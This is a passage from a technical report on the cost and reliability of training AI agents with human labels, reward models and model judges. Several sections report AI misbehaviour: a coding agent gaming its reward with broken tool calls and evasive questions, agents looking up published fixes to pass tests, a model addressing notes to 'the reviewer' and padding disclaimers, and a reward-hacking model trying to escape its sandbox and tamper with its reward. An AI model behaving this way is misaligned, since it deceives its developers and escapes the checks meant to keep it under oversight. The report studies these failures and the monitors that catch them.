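Chat datasets were much larger than 10,000 pairs. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine responses for each of 33,000 prompts. If each response were a trajectory that took 20 minutes to read, the reading would take 44,000 to 99,000 hours and cost $0.9 million to $2 million. Meta collected more than a million human comparisons for its Llama 2 models in 2023. Reading a million separate pairs of trajectories would cost about $13 million, which a leading laboratory could afford, but it would occupy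 more than 300 people full-time for a year.

### What the final result hides

Labellers could work nearly as fast as they do on chat if they read only the agent's last message, but they would miss any mistake it doesn't mention. In the kettle case, the last message tells the customer that the refund is on its way. It would be identical if the agent had first refunded another customer's order by mistake, so labellers comparing the two episodes would choose each about half the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an even split means equal scores, so the reward model learns not to penalise the mistaken refund. Collecting more labels of this kind only makes the estimate of equal scores more precise.

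In a related study, *The Observability Gap*, Wang and Wang (2026) asked a coding agent to write programs that build a 3D scene of a house with trees and cars. A person who saw only the rendered picture, never the code, commented on what was wrong. A successful scene had to contain every object, at a plausible size, standing on the ground and not overlapping. Three groups received increasingly detailed instructions and made ten attempts each. All 30 attempts failed the overlap test, so none succeeded.

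In the clearest example, accurate feedback led the agent back to its original error. The program checked each new object for collisions with everything in the scene, including the ground. Since trees and cars must touch the ground, every position counted as a collision, and the program ran out of time before placing them. The person saw only that the trees and cars were missing and said so. The agent rewrote the placement code and left the house out of the collision check, which put objects on top of one another. When the person reported the overlap, the agent restored the full check, and the trees and cars disappeared again.

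In a fourth group, Wang and Wang told the agent to exclude the ground from the check, and all three tests succeeded within three cycles of attempts and feedback. The comparison is not quite even, because the other groups stopped after two cycles and the hint contained the solution to the main difficulty. The study also used one task, one evaluator and one family of models. It supports a fairly narrow conclusion, that a person can describe a bad result correctly without giving the agent enough information to fix it.

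Hidden harm is a separate problem from hidden causes. Wang and Wang cite earlier work on it by Leon Lang and colleagues, which found that feedback can become systematically misleading when people see only part of an agent's behaviour. Experiments by Ma and colleagues suggest how often a good result conceals a bad step. They built puzzles in which a program has the right answer to each step, and had teams of agents solve them using five different models. Depending on the model, between 8% and 30% of the faulty steps occurred in puzzles that the agents still solved. A labeller who looked only at whether the agents had solved the puzzle would have missed all of these. Many such faults may be harmless in a puzzle, but a mistaken refund does harm even if the agent later issues the right one.

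Even a full trajectory can omit information that annotators need. A payment service's confirmation, for example, may not show which account received the money. Deshpande and colleagues did not ask annotators to verify information outside the record, and note that this would have taken longer. Wang and Wang propose an intermediate view, such as a summary of what the program did while running. For the shop, that could be a list of every record changed, payment made and message sent. The list would take a minute to read and would reveal the mistaken refund, but not whether the agent had followed the shop's policy in reaching its decision.

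### Judging one decision at a time

Labellers can also judge single decisions instead of whole episodes. Cheng and colleagues showed people a conversation between a user and an agent and asked whether the agent should answer from information it already had or call a tool to check again. An agent that looked up a share price three hours ago should probably check again, while one that looked up the size of a planet should not. They showed each conversation with three different time gaps before the user's last question.

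Agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). Alpha was 0.80 for the success verdicts collected by Sun and colleagues and 0.78 for the checks on flagged errors by Pisupati and colleagues. The three studies asked different questions, so comparing them doesn't show whether the length of what people read affected agreement. Cheng and colleagues also threw out surveys from people who repeatedly contradicted themselves, for example by wanting a fresh lookup after a few minutes but not after several hours.

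The labels cost about $1,800 in total, or roughly six cents per vote, with at least five votes on each of 5,592 cases. The price was low because the work was quick and the pay was low. Students received about $2.60 for a survey of 20 conversations, and crowd workers received about $4. Annotators also gave three votes for each conversation they read, one for each gap in time.

Cheng and colleagues dropped 46% of the cases from their evaluation because the average vote fell between the two options, which raises the price of a clear case from 32 to 60 cents. Five votes per case also give a measure of confidence that a single vote cannot, and the researchers used this measure in training. Their version of DPO requires a large gap between the preferred and rejected responses when the voters agreed, and almost none when the vote was close.

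Judging single decisions works better for some parts of the kettle case than for others. A labeller can easily say whether the agent should look up the order before refunding it. But whether the agent should offer a refund or a replacement depends on what happens afterwards, which a labeller who sees only that decision cannot know.

### How many labels training needs

Theory cannot give the number of labels for a particular agent, but it can show what makes the number grow. The most relevant result is a theorem by Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of human comparisons that suffices grows as

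labels ∝ κ² × d² × H⁵ / ε²

Here ε is the largest allowed gap in average reward between the trained policy and the best one. H is the number of steps in an episode, d is the number of features that describe each step, and κ depends on the range of possible rewards.

Dividing by ε² means that halving the shortfall takes four times as many labels, because random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. If 10,000 pairs costing about $133,000 achieve a certain shortfall, halving it would cost about $533,000 in total, and cutting it to a quarter would cost more than $2 million.

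The formula contains nothing about how the environment works. Zhan and colleagues achieve this by finishing all exploration before any person gives a label:

1. The algorithm interacts with the environment, without human feedback, to learn how actions change it.
2. It selects pairs of policies whose episodes should differ in ways that the pairs chosen so far do not cover.
3. It runs those policies and saves the trajectories.
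4. People compare the trajectories in each pair.
5. The algorithm fits a reward function to the comparisons and finds the policy that scores best under it.

An earlier algorithm, by Pacchiano and colleagues, needed people throughout exploration. Its label requirement includes a term equal to the number of states squared, times the number of actions, times d. In a small environment with 1,000 states, ten actions and 20 features (d = 20), that term is 200 million. The corresponding term in the newer bound, κ²d², is 40,000 if κ is 10. These figures are relative sizes, not label counts, but they show how much human work the separation can avoid.

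Separating exploration from labelling does not reduce the number of episodes the environment has to run. Both algorithms that Zhan and colleagues compare need the same order of trajectories. However, labellers no longer have to judge every episode or wait for the agent between comparisons, and the developer can reuse the trajectories to learn a different preference.

The theorem assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, and that the first step produces an accurate model of the environment. A language model's reward model does not use a short list of known features, and nobody has an accurate model of every service that an agent might call. The bound grows with the fifth power of H, so doubling the length of an episode multiplies it by 32. But it is an upper bound, so training may succeed with far fewer labels, and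 the number needed may grow more slowly.

A different objective can reduce the number of labels needed for a given accuracy. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) describes recent results in which the number of samples grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε² when the objective includes RLHF's usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Halving the shortfall ε then takes twice as many labels instead of four times as many. These results measure the shortfall on the penalised objective, and the version for stored data requires the data to cover the best policy's behaviour. They also concern single responses, so they do not establish the same reduction for an agent with many turns.

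### When one episode nearly always wins

A large range of rewards makes comparisons less informative. Suppose one episode in the kettle case refunds the right customer and the other refunds a stranger. Almost every labeller will prefer the first, so after a few such labels, more of them add little, and they don't show which of two correct refunds is better.

In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people prefer one episode to another depends on the gap between their scores. If the scores are equal, people prefer each episode 50% of the time. A gap of 1 raises the rate for the higher-scoring episode to 73%, and about five labels are enough for that change to equal the standard error. If the gap is already 5, people choose the higher-scoring episode 99.3% of the time, and widening the gap to 6 raises that to 99.8%. It takes about 370 labels for this smaller change to equal the standard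 error.

In the theorem by Zhan and colleagues, κ measures this effect and grows exponentially with the largest total reward an episode can earn. It is about 9.5 when that maximum is 2 and about 150 when it is 5. The bound on the number of labels scales with κ², so raising the maximum from 2 to 5 multiplies the bound by about 250. Long episodes make the problem worse if the agent can earn rewards at every step, because the maximum then rises with the number of steps.

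Zhan and colleagues partly address this by having people compare two actions from the same state instead of two whole episodes. The labeller judges how well things would turn out if the agent took each action and then behaved perfectly. The exponential factor then depends on the most that one action can gain or lose, which is never more than the range for the whole episode and often much less. For instance, an agent that looks up the wrong order loses little, because it can then look up the right one. This method assumes that the environment's behavior is already known and that people can imagine how a perfect agent would continue from each point.

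Comparing single actions instead of whole episodes helps less when actions have irreversible side effects. Zhan and colleagues expect single actions to matter little because a good policy can usually recover from a mistake. But an agent cannot recall an email or reverse a card payment, so one such action may put nearly the whole value of the episode at stake. Action comparisons should therefore save the most labels on the reversible parts of a task. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a theoretical analysis of when feedback on whole episodes is as informative as feedback on each step.

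Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, removed the exponential dependence for single responses. They explain that many training methods compare the current policy's responses with those of a fixed opponent, the original model. As the policy improves, its responses are preferred nearly every time, and the labels stop showing how to improve it further. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, trains the policy against a fixed opponent for a while, then makes the trained policy the next opponent. Each round needs to improve the reward only modestly, so the comparisons stay informative.

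The resulting bound grows with the seventh power of the reward range, so doubling the range multiplies the bound by 128. By comparison, under the exponential factor in the theorem by Zhan and colleagues, raising the range from 5 to 10 multiplies the number of labels by more than 20,000. Chen and colleagues assume that each prompt receives one response and that preferences are linear in known features. They leave conversations with several turns to future work.

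In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model, the practical gain was small. After three rounds of training, SE-POPO beat the starting model in 73.3% of comparisons on held-out prompts, while repeated DPO reached 72.4%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a public chat benchmark, SE-POPO scored 40.1 and DPO 36.1. A reward model supplied the training labels, so the experiments did not measure how much human work the method saves. A separate test supported the advice about opponents. After three rounds of DPO, the win rate was 91.2% when both responses came from the current policy and 89.4% when one came from the original model.

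Later work has refined the choice of comparisons but has not extended it to agents. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) track which kinds of response pair people have already compared and steer the policy towards the others. Their guarantee adapts to the data and can be tighter than a worst-case bound, but it uses a margin of uncertainty that can grow exponentially with the permitted scale of rewards. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves a bound that is polynomial in every parameter, but for a setting without prompts.

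The theory can still help a developer with a limited budget choose which pairs to label. If a capable agent is compared with a much weaker one, the labeller spends 40 minutes confirming what everyone expected. Two attempts by the current policy will usually be closer in quality. Before anyone reads these pairs, a program can discard those in which one attempt plainly failed.

### Labels from judges

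A language model can judge the trajectories instead of people. Ma and colleagues cite an average cost of $1.80 per trajectory for labels from OpenAI's o1 model in an earlier dataset, ranging from $0.37 to $4.14 depending on the agent system. At the average price, judging the 20,000 trajectories in 10,000 pairs would cost $36,000, about a quarter of the middle estimate for people. The saving is smaller than for chat labels because the model also has to process the whole trajectory, and longer trajectories cost more.

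Cheaper models tend to make more mistakes. Sun and colleagues conclude that reliable judges cost too much for the millions of verdicts that training can require. They trained smaller judges that cost 30 to 60 times less than the leading ones, using nearly 100,000 trajectory judgements labelled without new human annotation. They still relied on their 1,019 human-labelled trajectories to check the judges' accuracy.

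With the work divided that way, the developer can use one set of human-labelled trajectories to test every judge it considers. At 43 minutes each, 1,000 trajectories with three readers cost about $14,000. Some of the labelling has to continue, however, because new models make new kinds of mistakes.

People can also write a standard once and let software apply it repeatedly. In one dataset that Ma and colleagues describe, an expert defined the expected course of action for each of 637 prompts, and a program extended the labels to 5,169 trajectories, about eight per prompt. Ma and colleagues' own puzzles come with the correct answer to every step, so labelling another trajectory costs essentially nothing. Both approaches work best where the right course of action is known in advance, and are less useful for preferences about tone or for choosing between two acceptable ways to handle a complaint.

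### Learning from the people who use the agent

Users judge an agent's work as they use it. Cursor's training of its Composer coding agent is the most detailed public example of training on these judgments. Jackson and colleagues say the main reason for this approach is that people are hard to simulate. A sandbox can quite faithfully reproduce the computer that runs the agent's commands, but not the programmer who reads the results and decides what to ask for next.

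The signals come from software on the user's machine, which records how people respond to the agent. Part of the reward depends on the edits that the agent makes to their code. Each training cycle has four stages:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version and converts their responses into rewards.
2. The training system updates the model's weights.
3. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for serious regressions.
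4. If the results are good, the new version goes to users.

The five-hour cycle keeps nearly all the training data on-policy, meaning it comes from the same version of the model that the system is updating. Jackson and colleagues report that the signal is still noisy and that training needs large batches to make progress. Older data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

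In the live comparison, more of Composer 1.5's edits survived, users sent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response delay fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not report how many users took part or how uncertain the figures are. The changes are modest, but they may add up for a company that can repeat the process several times a day.

Cursor's agent avoided bad rewards by issuing broken tool calls, which Cursor now counts as failures instead of discarding. More subtly, it also began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Such questions are often appropriate, but the reward never gave the agent a reason to stop asking them, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

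Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch, since people who want working code will not accept an agent that avoids the work. This is a fair point about coding, where the user usually suffers from the agent's mistakes. It applies less well to the kettle case, because a customer who receives twice the correct refund is unlikely to complain. An agent trained on customer satisfaction could therefore learn to overpay, and the shop would need a second signal, such as a check on the amount refunded.

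Labels from users also cost money, because Cursor pays for the systems that collect the data and that test and deploy each version. When a new version turns out worse, users get a worse product. A company without many users cannot gather billions of tokens every few hours, however much it spends on labelling.

Longer tasks will slow feedback. Composer's users currently respond within about an hour of a suggested edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background for several hours at a time. They expect feedback to be less frequent but clearer, because users will be judging finished work. Some consequences take even longer to appear. If a customer disputes a refund three weeks after an agent handled it, a shop that updates its agent every five hours will have made about 100 updates in the meantime.

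## Training a reward model to judge actions

Developers train a reward model so that people don't have to read every rollout. A training run can need hundreds of thousands of scores, so the cost per score and the error rate both matter.

### What the model reads and returns

In the kettle case, the reward model takes as input the customer's message, the shop's refund policy, a description of each tool, and every turn with its result. It needs the tool descriptions because a sensible-looking call can break a tool's rules. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to copy files with a command that works only inside the current folder. The command fits the user's request, and only the tool's description shows that the agent should have changed folder first.

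The intermediate turns matter too. In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) asked a judge whether recordings of computer tasks satisfied their instructions, but withheld parts of each recording. The judge scored 49.1%, no better than guessing, when it saw only the instruction and the last screenshot. It scored 57.7% when it saw the instruction and the list of actions but no screenshots.

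The simplest output is one score per trajectory. Training uses the same loss as for chat, with trajectories in place of replies:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred trajectory) − r(rejected trajectory))

The model has to process both trajectories to compute this loss. It therefore processes 100,000 tokens to train on a single preference between two 50,000-token trajectories.

Another design reads two candidates together and names the better one. Li, Yao and colleagues trained such models on single turns. The input is the history h up to that turn, two possible next actions a₁ and a₂ in random order, and the tool descriptions m. The output y is the position of the better action:

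loss = −log p(y | h, a₁, a₂, m)

One variant also learns to reproduce a larger model's reasoning before it answers. Another learns through GRPO. It writes several chains of reasoning, each ending in an answer, and receives a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one.

A process reward model can score every turn, but it needs labels for turns as well. Li, Yao and colleagues obtained some of these labels by letting an agent attempt whole tasks, keeping the failures, and having a language model find the first wrong action and write a better one.

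### Why long trajectories cost more to score

A reward model's computing grows faster than the length of what it reads, because each token also has to be compared with all the tokens before it. For a standard language model, a rough count is

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens + 2 × layers × width × tokens²

For a reward model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers of width 4,096, scoring a 500-token chat exchange takes about 8 trillion operations, almost all of them spent applying the model's weights to each token. Scoring a 50,000-token agent trajectory takes about 1,450 trillion operations, and nearly half of them come from attention, which grows with the square of the text's length. The trajectory is 100 times as long as the chat exchange but takes about 180 times as much computing to score.

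Training on a trajectory takes about three times as much computing as scoring it. Training on 10,000 pairs of 50,000-token trajectories would take about 60 hours on one processor that sustains 400 trillion operations per second, or $150 at $2.50 an hour. Real runs are less efficient, partly because such long inputs have to be split across several processors. Even if the computing cost ten times as much, it would add little to the $133,000 that labelling these pairs might cost.

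Prompted judges are much more expensive to run. Suppose a judge checks the kettle case against five criteria: the right customer, the right amount, confirmation before the refund, an accurate email and a polite tone. If it checks each criterion in a separate call, it reads a 50,000-token trajectory five times, or 250,000 tokens. At $1 per million tokens, the reading costs 25 cents instead of 5 cents.

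Here are the costs for one update with 512 rollouts, leaving out the text that the judges write:

| Method of scoring | Per trajectory | Per update |
|---|---|---|
| Trained 8-billion-parameter model | $0.0025 | $1.30 |
| Prompted judge, one call | $0.05 | $26 |
| Prompted judge, five calls | $0.25 | $128 |
| GPT-5.5 using tools to inspect the trajectory | $0.40 | $207 |

Lù and colleagues measured the average in the last row on recordings with a median of 121 steps, not on the 50,000-token example. A judge that inspects a trajectory with tools can skip parts of it, but each tool call lengthens the conversation, which the model then processes again. GPT-5.5 made about 19 tool calls and processed 514,000 input tokens per trajectory.

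Putting the trajectory before the criterion in the prompt avoids much of the repeated reading, because the provider can store the processed trajectory and reuse it for the next criterion. If reused text is billed at a tenth of the normal price, five calls would cost 7 cents instead of 25. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same arrangement for tool descriptions, which every attempt at a task shares.

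Comparing trajectories and scoring individual turns also increase the number of tokens a judge must process. A judge that compares two trajectories in both orders, to cancel any bias toward the one shown first, processes the equivalent of four trajectories. If a 50,000-token trajectory has 20 equal turns, scoring each in a separate call with the history up to that point takes 525,000 tokens. A model that returns all 20 scores in one pass processes the trajectory only once.

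### Scores, critiques and prompted judges

A model that writes a critique before its verdict can learn from relatively few labels. *One Model to Critique Them All* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2025) presents ToolRM, a family of such models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. A program labels the training pairs by comparing each response with a known correct one. A response scores 0 if it makes the wrong number of calls or repeats a call. Otherwise, its score is the average share of arguments that match the correct calls. If the correct call refunds $40 on order 1182 and the response refunds $45 on the same order, one of the two arguments matches and the score is 0.5.

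The response with the higher score is labelled as preferred, and ToolRM learns through GRPO to end its critique by choosing that response. Li, Tu and colleagues first trained a model on the scores themselves, but that model learned to imitate the distribution of scores in the training data without analysing the calls.

The best ToolRM model reached 71.9% on 2,983 test pairs after training on about 30,000. InternLM2-7B-Reward, a scoring model whose developers used 2.4 million pairs, reached 71.2%, and Claude 4 Sonnet, the best prompted judge, reached 64.2%. Models that compare responses had to choose correctly with the pair shown in both orders, so random guessing would earn them 25%, compared with 50% for a scoring model. But on tasks with several turns, InternLM2 led ToolRM by 61% to 52%.

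Training also shortened the critiques from an average of 3,211 tokens to 1,111 in a test where an agent used them to correct its own calls, and the corrections improved slightly. ToolRM judges one response at a time, given the conversation so far, so these results don't show how well it would judge a whole episode.

Wang, Hu and colleagues tested judgments of whole episodes with Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of trajectories. Both trajectories in a pair attempt the same task with the same tools, and the worse one contains a hard-to-spot fault, such as an invented tool result or a plan that ignores the user's latest change. Most of the trajectories came from ordinary attempts by several agents, and the researchers altered others to add faults. Language models supplied the labels. Two people independently checked 291 pairs and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 to 0.86 depending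 on task type (1 is perfect agreement).

The best model of each design scored as follows:

| Design | Labels used for training | Work for one verdict | Whole trajectories | Single responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring model | 2.4 million pairs for InternLM2 | Reads each trajectory once and returns a number | 69.2% | 71.2% |
| Trained critic | 30,000 pairs for ToolRM | Reads both candidates and writes a critique | 66.5% | 71.9% |
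| Prompted judge | None, but needs a labelled test set | Reads both candidates with a large model and gives reasons | 70.0% | 64.2% |

The top models differ between the two accuracy columns. The critic that reached 66.5% is RRM-32B from Microsoft. The best judge and the best scoring model are less than a point apart, which is too small a gap to matter because the average gives equal weight to groups with as few as 51 pairs. Differences were larger within types of task. When the right behaviour was to refuse a harmful request, scoring models got 49% to 59% of pairs right, while prompted judges got 41% to 85%.

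An accuracy of 70% is still useful. Wang and colleagues had several models choose the best of four attempts at separate tool-use tasks. Random choice gave a benchmark score of 49.3, and perfect choice would have given 61.5. The prompted judge Qwen-Plus scored 55.1, achieving about half of the possible gain over random choice, and the scoring model Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 52.1, achieving about a quarter.

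Prompted judges can also produce training pairs for a cheaper scoring model. Wang and colleagues estimate the number of judge calls as

calls = tasks × (attempts × judges + pairs × checks)

Judging 1,000 tasks takes 28,000 model calls if each task has eight attempts and four pairs, three judges score each attempt, and each pair is checked once. If each trajectory is 50,000 tokens long and reading costs $1 per million tokens, the total reading cost is about $1,600, or 40 cents for each of the 4,000 pairs. Having a person read both trajectories would cost about $13 per pair. Model judges are much cheaper, but the reward model will also learn their mistakes.

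Better instructions can make a prompted judge more accurate, up to a point. *The Verification Horizon* describes five versions of a prompt for a judge that grades complete software projects. Early versions of the judge ran too few tests, repaired the code before grading it, or excused failures. Between the first and fourth versions, the share of tasks on which the judge picked the project with the best test results rose from 57.9% to 67.4%. The fifth version, which had many more rules, reduced it to 59.6%.

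### How accuracy changes with length

Plan-RewardBench provides the most direct evidence on length, but its two measures point in different directions. Counted in tokens, accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several models did worse than chance. Prompted judges dropped most, probably because they read two trajectories at once. Counted in turns, the scoring models did worst on the longest episodes:

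| Turns | Prompted judges | Scoring models |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

Episodes with the same number of turns can differ widely in token count, because one tool result may contain a single number or an entire file. The mix of tasks also changes with episode length. Many of the shortest episodes test whether the agent should use a tool at all, and judges often preferred an agent that made unnecessary calls over one that answered directly.

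The drop above 32,000 tokens is probably based on few cases. The average input for one trajectory was between about 1,200 and 6,500 tokens, depending on the type of task, and the longest was under 30,000. An input above 32,000 must therefore combine two unusually long trajectories. A developer whose agent produces 50,000-token trajectories would have to test the reward model on those, because the published accuracy figures come mostly from much shorter ones.

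In *CUARewardBench*, by the Youtu-Agent Team (2025), experts labelled 272 trajectories and 346 individual steps from agents that operate desktop software. All the trajectories had fewer than 25 steps, so the benchmark adds little evidence about trajectory length. The best single judge, GLM-4.5V, judged about 80% to 82% of whole trajectories correctly, depending on the prompt, but no single judge reached 70% on individual steps. Some errors came from missing information rather than poor reasoning. For example, when a task was to shrink an image below 600 KB, no screenshot showed the file's size.

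The Youtu-Agent Team made the verdicts more reliable by accepting them only when three judge runs agreed. The accepted verdicts were correct for 89.8% of the trajectories judged successful and 93.3% of those judged failures. The published rates imply that the runs disagreed on about 35% of trajectories, so each usable verdict took about 4.6 calls on average instead of one. The unused trajectories also cost money to generate, and they may be the difficult cases from which the agent would learn most.

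ToolPRMBench tests the judgement of single turns with 984 cases, each containing a correct action and a plausible wrong one. Three language models checked the labels, and their verdicts matched human judgement on 96 of 100 sampled cases. The 4-billion-parameter model that Li, Yao and colleagues trained with GRPO averaged 78.6%, ahead of Claude 4.5 Haiku at 75.1%. Its lead came entirely from one of the four task groups, part of which the researchers had used for training. It scored 86% on that group, while the leading commercial models scored 41% to 46%. Claude scored higher on the two groups left out of training.

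### How often judges miss side effects

Lù and colleagues designed AgentHorizon to test whether judges notice small but important departures from an instruction. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. Swapping the recordings within a pair produced coherent work that didn't match the instruction. The benchmark has 1,373 cases, and the researchers put 528 of them into a hard set because three open models often misjudged them.

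The best judge, GPT-5.5 with tools, reached 80.9% on the hard set. This figure averages accuracy on correct and mismatched recordings, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-5.5 scored 68.6% when it received the whole recording at once. The open model Qwen 3.6 27B did better with the whole recording (77.6%) than with tools (70.4%). Qwen can run on a developer's own hardware, so it may be more practical for scoring large numbers of rollouts.

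Side effects were the hardest mistakes to identify. In one case, the agent was supposed to update a project board and post the status in Slack, but the recording showed it posting to a channel that reached all staff. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the work because the requested update existed, and GPT-5.5 rejected it. An agent that sends the right refund email to the wrong customer makes the same kind of mistake.

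Across the full benchmark, GPT-5.5 identified 24.1% of the harmful side effects and Claude Opus 4.7 identified 12.1%. Two of the ten judges identified none. A judge got credit only if it both rejected the recording and named the type of mistake.

The share of harmful episodes that would earn a reward is lower, and the published results set an upper limit on it. The hard set contains 301 mismatched recordings, including 107 side-effect cases. GPT-5.5 accepted about 30 of the 301, so even if all 30 were side effects, it missed at most 28% of the side-effect cases. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted about 74, so it could have missed as many as 69%. A judge that only returns pass or fail may therefore catch most side effects, but it is much less dependable at identifying what went wrong.

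Wang and colleagues found that judges often overlooked a safety violation at the end of an episode when it followed a series of helpful turns. *CUARewardBench* counts both harmful side effects and unfinished tasks as failures, so its accuracy figures don't separate the two.

### Why a reward model wears out

A reward model usually learns from trajectories that an early version of the policy produced. As training changes the policy, the reward model has to score behaviour that its training pairs did not include. Two of the models that Li, Yao and colleagues trained by imitation did 20.4% and 13.6% worse than the untrained model on task groups outside their training data. Training with GRPO instead produced a 21.8% improvement on the same groups, so the training method also affects how well a reward model performs on unfamiliar tasks.

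Optimisation makes the problem worse because it increases the probability of episodes that the reward model overrates. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, weighted by β, the best policy multiplies the probability of each episode with reward r by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If one episode in 1,000 includes a false claim that a supervisor approved the refund, and the reward model mistakenly gives such episodes three extra points, their share rises to 2% when β is 1 and to 96% when β is 0.3, assuming all other episodes score equally. The error would barely affect the reward model's results in a test on trajectories from the starting policy.

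Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect for single responses in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimised policies against a smaller model, the score it gave kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. Larger reward models and more training data allowed more improvement before the decline.

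*The Verification Horizon* reports a similar pattern in coding agents in June 2026, although the reward there came from tests. During training, some agents learned to look up the published fix for a bug instead of working it out. The Qwen Team added a monitor that checked each agent's commands, network access and files, and penalised such shortcuts. These are the average results on three coding benchmarks:

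| Result | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

About 42% of passes by the agent trained without the monitor involved a shortcut. Someone who looked only at total passes would have chosen the worse agent. But the same monitor penalised shortcuts in training and counted them in this comparison, so any shortcut it couldn't detect counts as a clean pass.

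The Qwen Team kept the monitor up to date by sampling new trajectories after each stage of training, having another agent look for unfamiliar shortcuts, and adding the recurring ones to the monitor's list. In web design, agents rewarded by judges that read code and looked at static screenshots learned to write longer and longer code. A judge that clicked through the page in a browser gave better results on test tasks, and code length stayed stable.

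A developer can refresh a reward model in much the same way, by labelling recent trajectories and training on them. At the middle estimate given earlier for human labels, 1,000 new pairs cost about $13,000, while the extra computing costs perhaps tens of dollars. How often to refresh the model should depend on how quickly the policy changes. If the reward keeps rising but a small set of fresh human verdicts shows no improvement, the reward model needs new labels.

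### What wrong rewards cost Anthropic

Errors in a reward can waste the training that uses it. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model after finding signs of reward hacking. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when the task didn't mention a reviewer. It also added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic returned to an earlier copy of the model and changed the environments before resuming training.

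The company has not published the cost. If the run used 10,000 processors at $2 an hour, three days would have cost $1.4 million, not counting the work of finding and repairing the fault.

The month-long freeze in April dealt with the wider problem that Anthropic was creating training environments faster than its staff could check them. Some runs had also accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's private reasoning, which could teach a model to hide that reasoning. During the freeze, the company rebuilt its review process and flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for faults including rewards that a model could get by cheating, broken tasks and misconfigured software. Fixed environments needed a new certificate before returning to training.

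Human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the automatic warnings and left faulty environments in use. A budget for checking rewards therefore has to include the time of people who can investigate each warning properly.

Reward hacking can affect a model's behavior beyond the faulty task. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments selected because they allowed cheating. In later simulations, the model tried to escape its sandbox, attacked simulated systems and tampered with its own reward. Ordinary training contains far less reward hacking than this experiment did, and the company's production models did not behave as badly in the same simulations.

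### The case for tests, and what they miss

These problems are a strong reason to use verifiable rewards wherever possible. A database check is no less accurate when the agent's writing style changes. The compute it needs depends on the size of the final state, not the length of the trajectory, so checking whether the shop issued one refund for the right amount takes about as long after 50 turns as after three.

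However, a test can be wrong from the start. The Qwen Team built coding tasks from software changes on GitHub and found instructions that depended on private discussions, tests of features that the instructions never mentioned, and tests that required code to reproduce the original programmer's typos. Tasks that an agent never solved were much more likely to have such faults, so some rollouts on apparently difficult tasks were wasted. Removing the faulty tasks improved training results on two of three coding benchmarks and left the third about the same.

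Even a correct test covers only part of what people want. For example, a web page can run without errors and still look bad. A complete software project can need hundreds of tests, and different designs fail in ways that nobody anticipated when writing the tests.

Combining tests with a judge limits cost and opportunities for reward hacking. If the developer tests every episode and sends only the passes to a judge, a 40% pass rate reduces the number of judged episodes from 512 to about 205 per update. At 25 cents each, judging costs $51 instead of $128. The test prevents an agent from earning a reward for a polite message about a refund it never issued, leaving the judge to assess mainly confirmation, tone and unrequested actions. This gives no credit for partial progress, so it works best once the agent passes reasonably often.

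## Generating episodes and updating the model

A developer who has tasks, sandboxes and a way to score episodes can train the agent in rounds of rollouts and updates. The largest expense is usually time on the graphics processors (GPUs) that run and train the model, and the GPUs are idle for much of that time.

### One training round

Suppose a round covers eight customer-service cases, including the kettle case, with eight attempts at each. The table shows how the 64 episodes move through a synchronous system, in which each stage waits for the one before it. One set of GPUs generates the episodes, another trains the model, and CPUs run the sandboxes.

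| Step | Hardware at work | Hardware that waits |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the tasks | One CPU, briefly | Everything else |
| Start a sandbox for each episode | CPUs, disks and the network | All GPUs |
| Write a turn | Generation GPUs | Training GPUs and the episode's sandbox |
| Run the tool call | CPUs | Training GPUs, and generation GPUs with no other episode to work on |
| Score the finished episodes | CPUs for tests, GPUs for reward models and judges | Training GPUs |
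| Compute advantages and update the weights | Training GPUs | Generation GPUs and sandboxes |
| Send the new weights to the generation GPUs | The network | All GPUs |

Writing turns and running tools alternate until each episode ends. After the last step, the next round begins with new tasks and fresh sandboxes.

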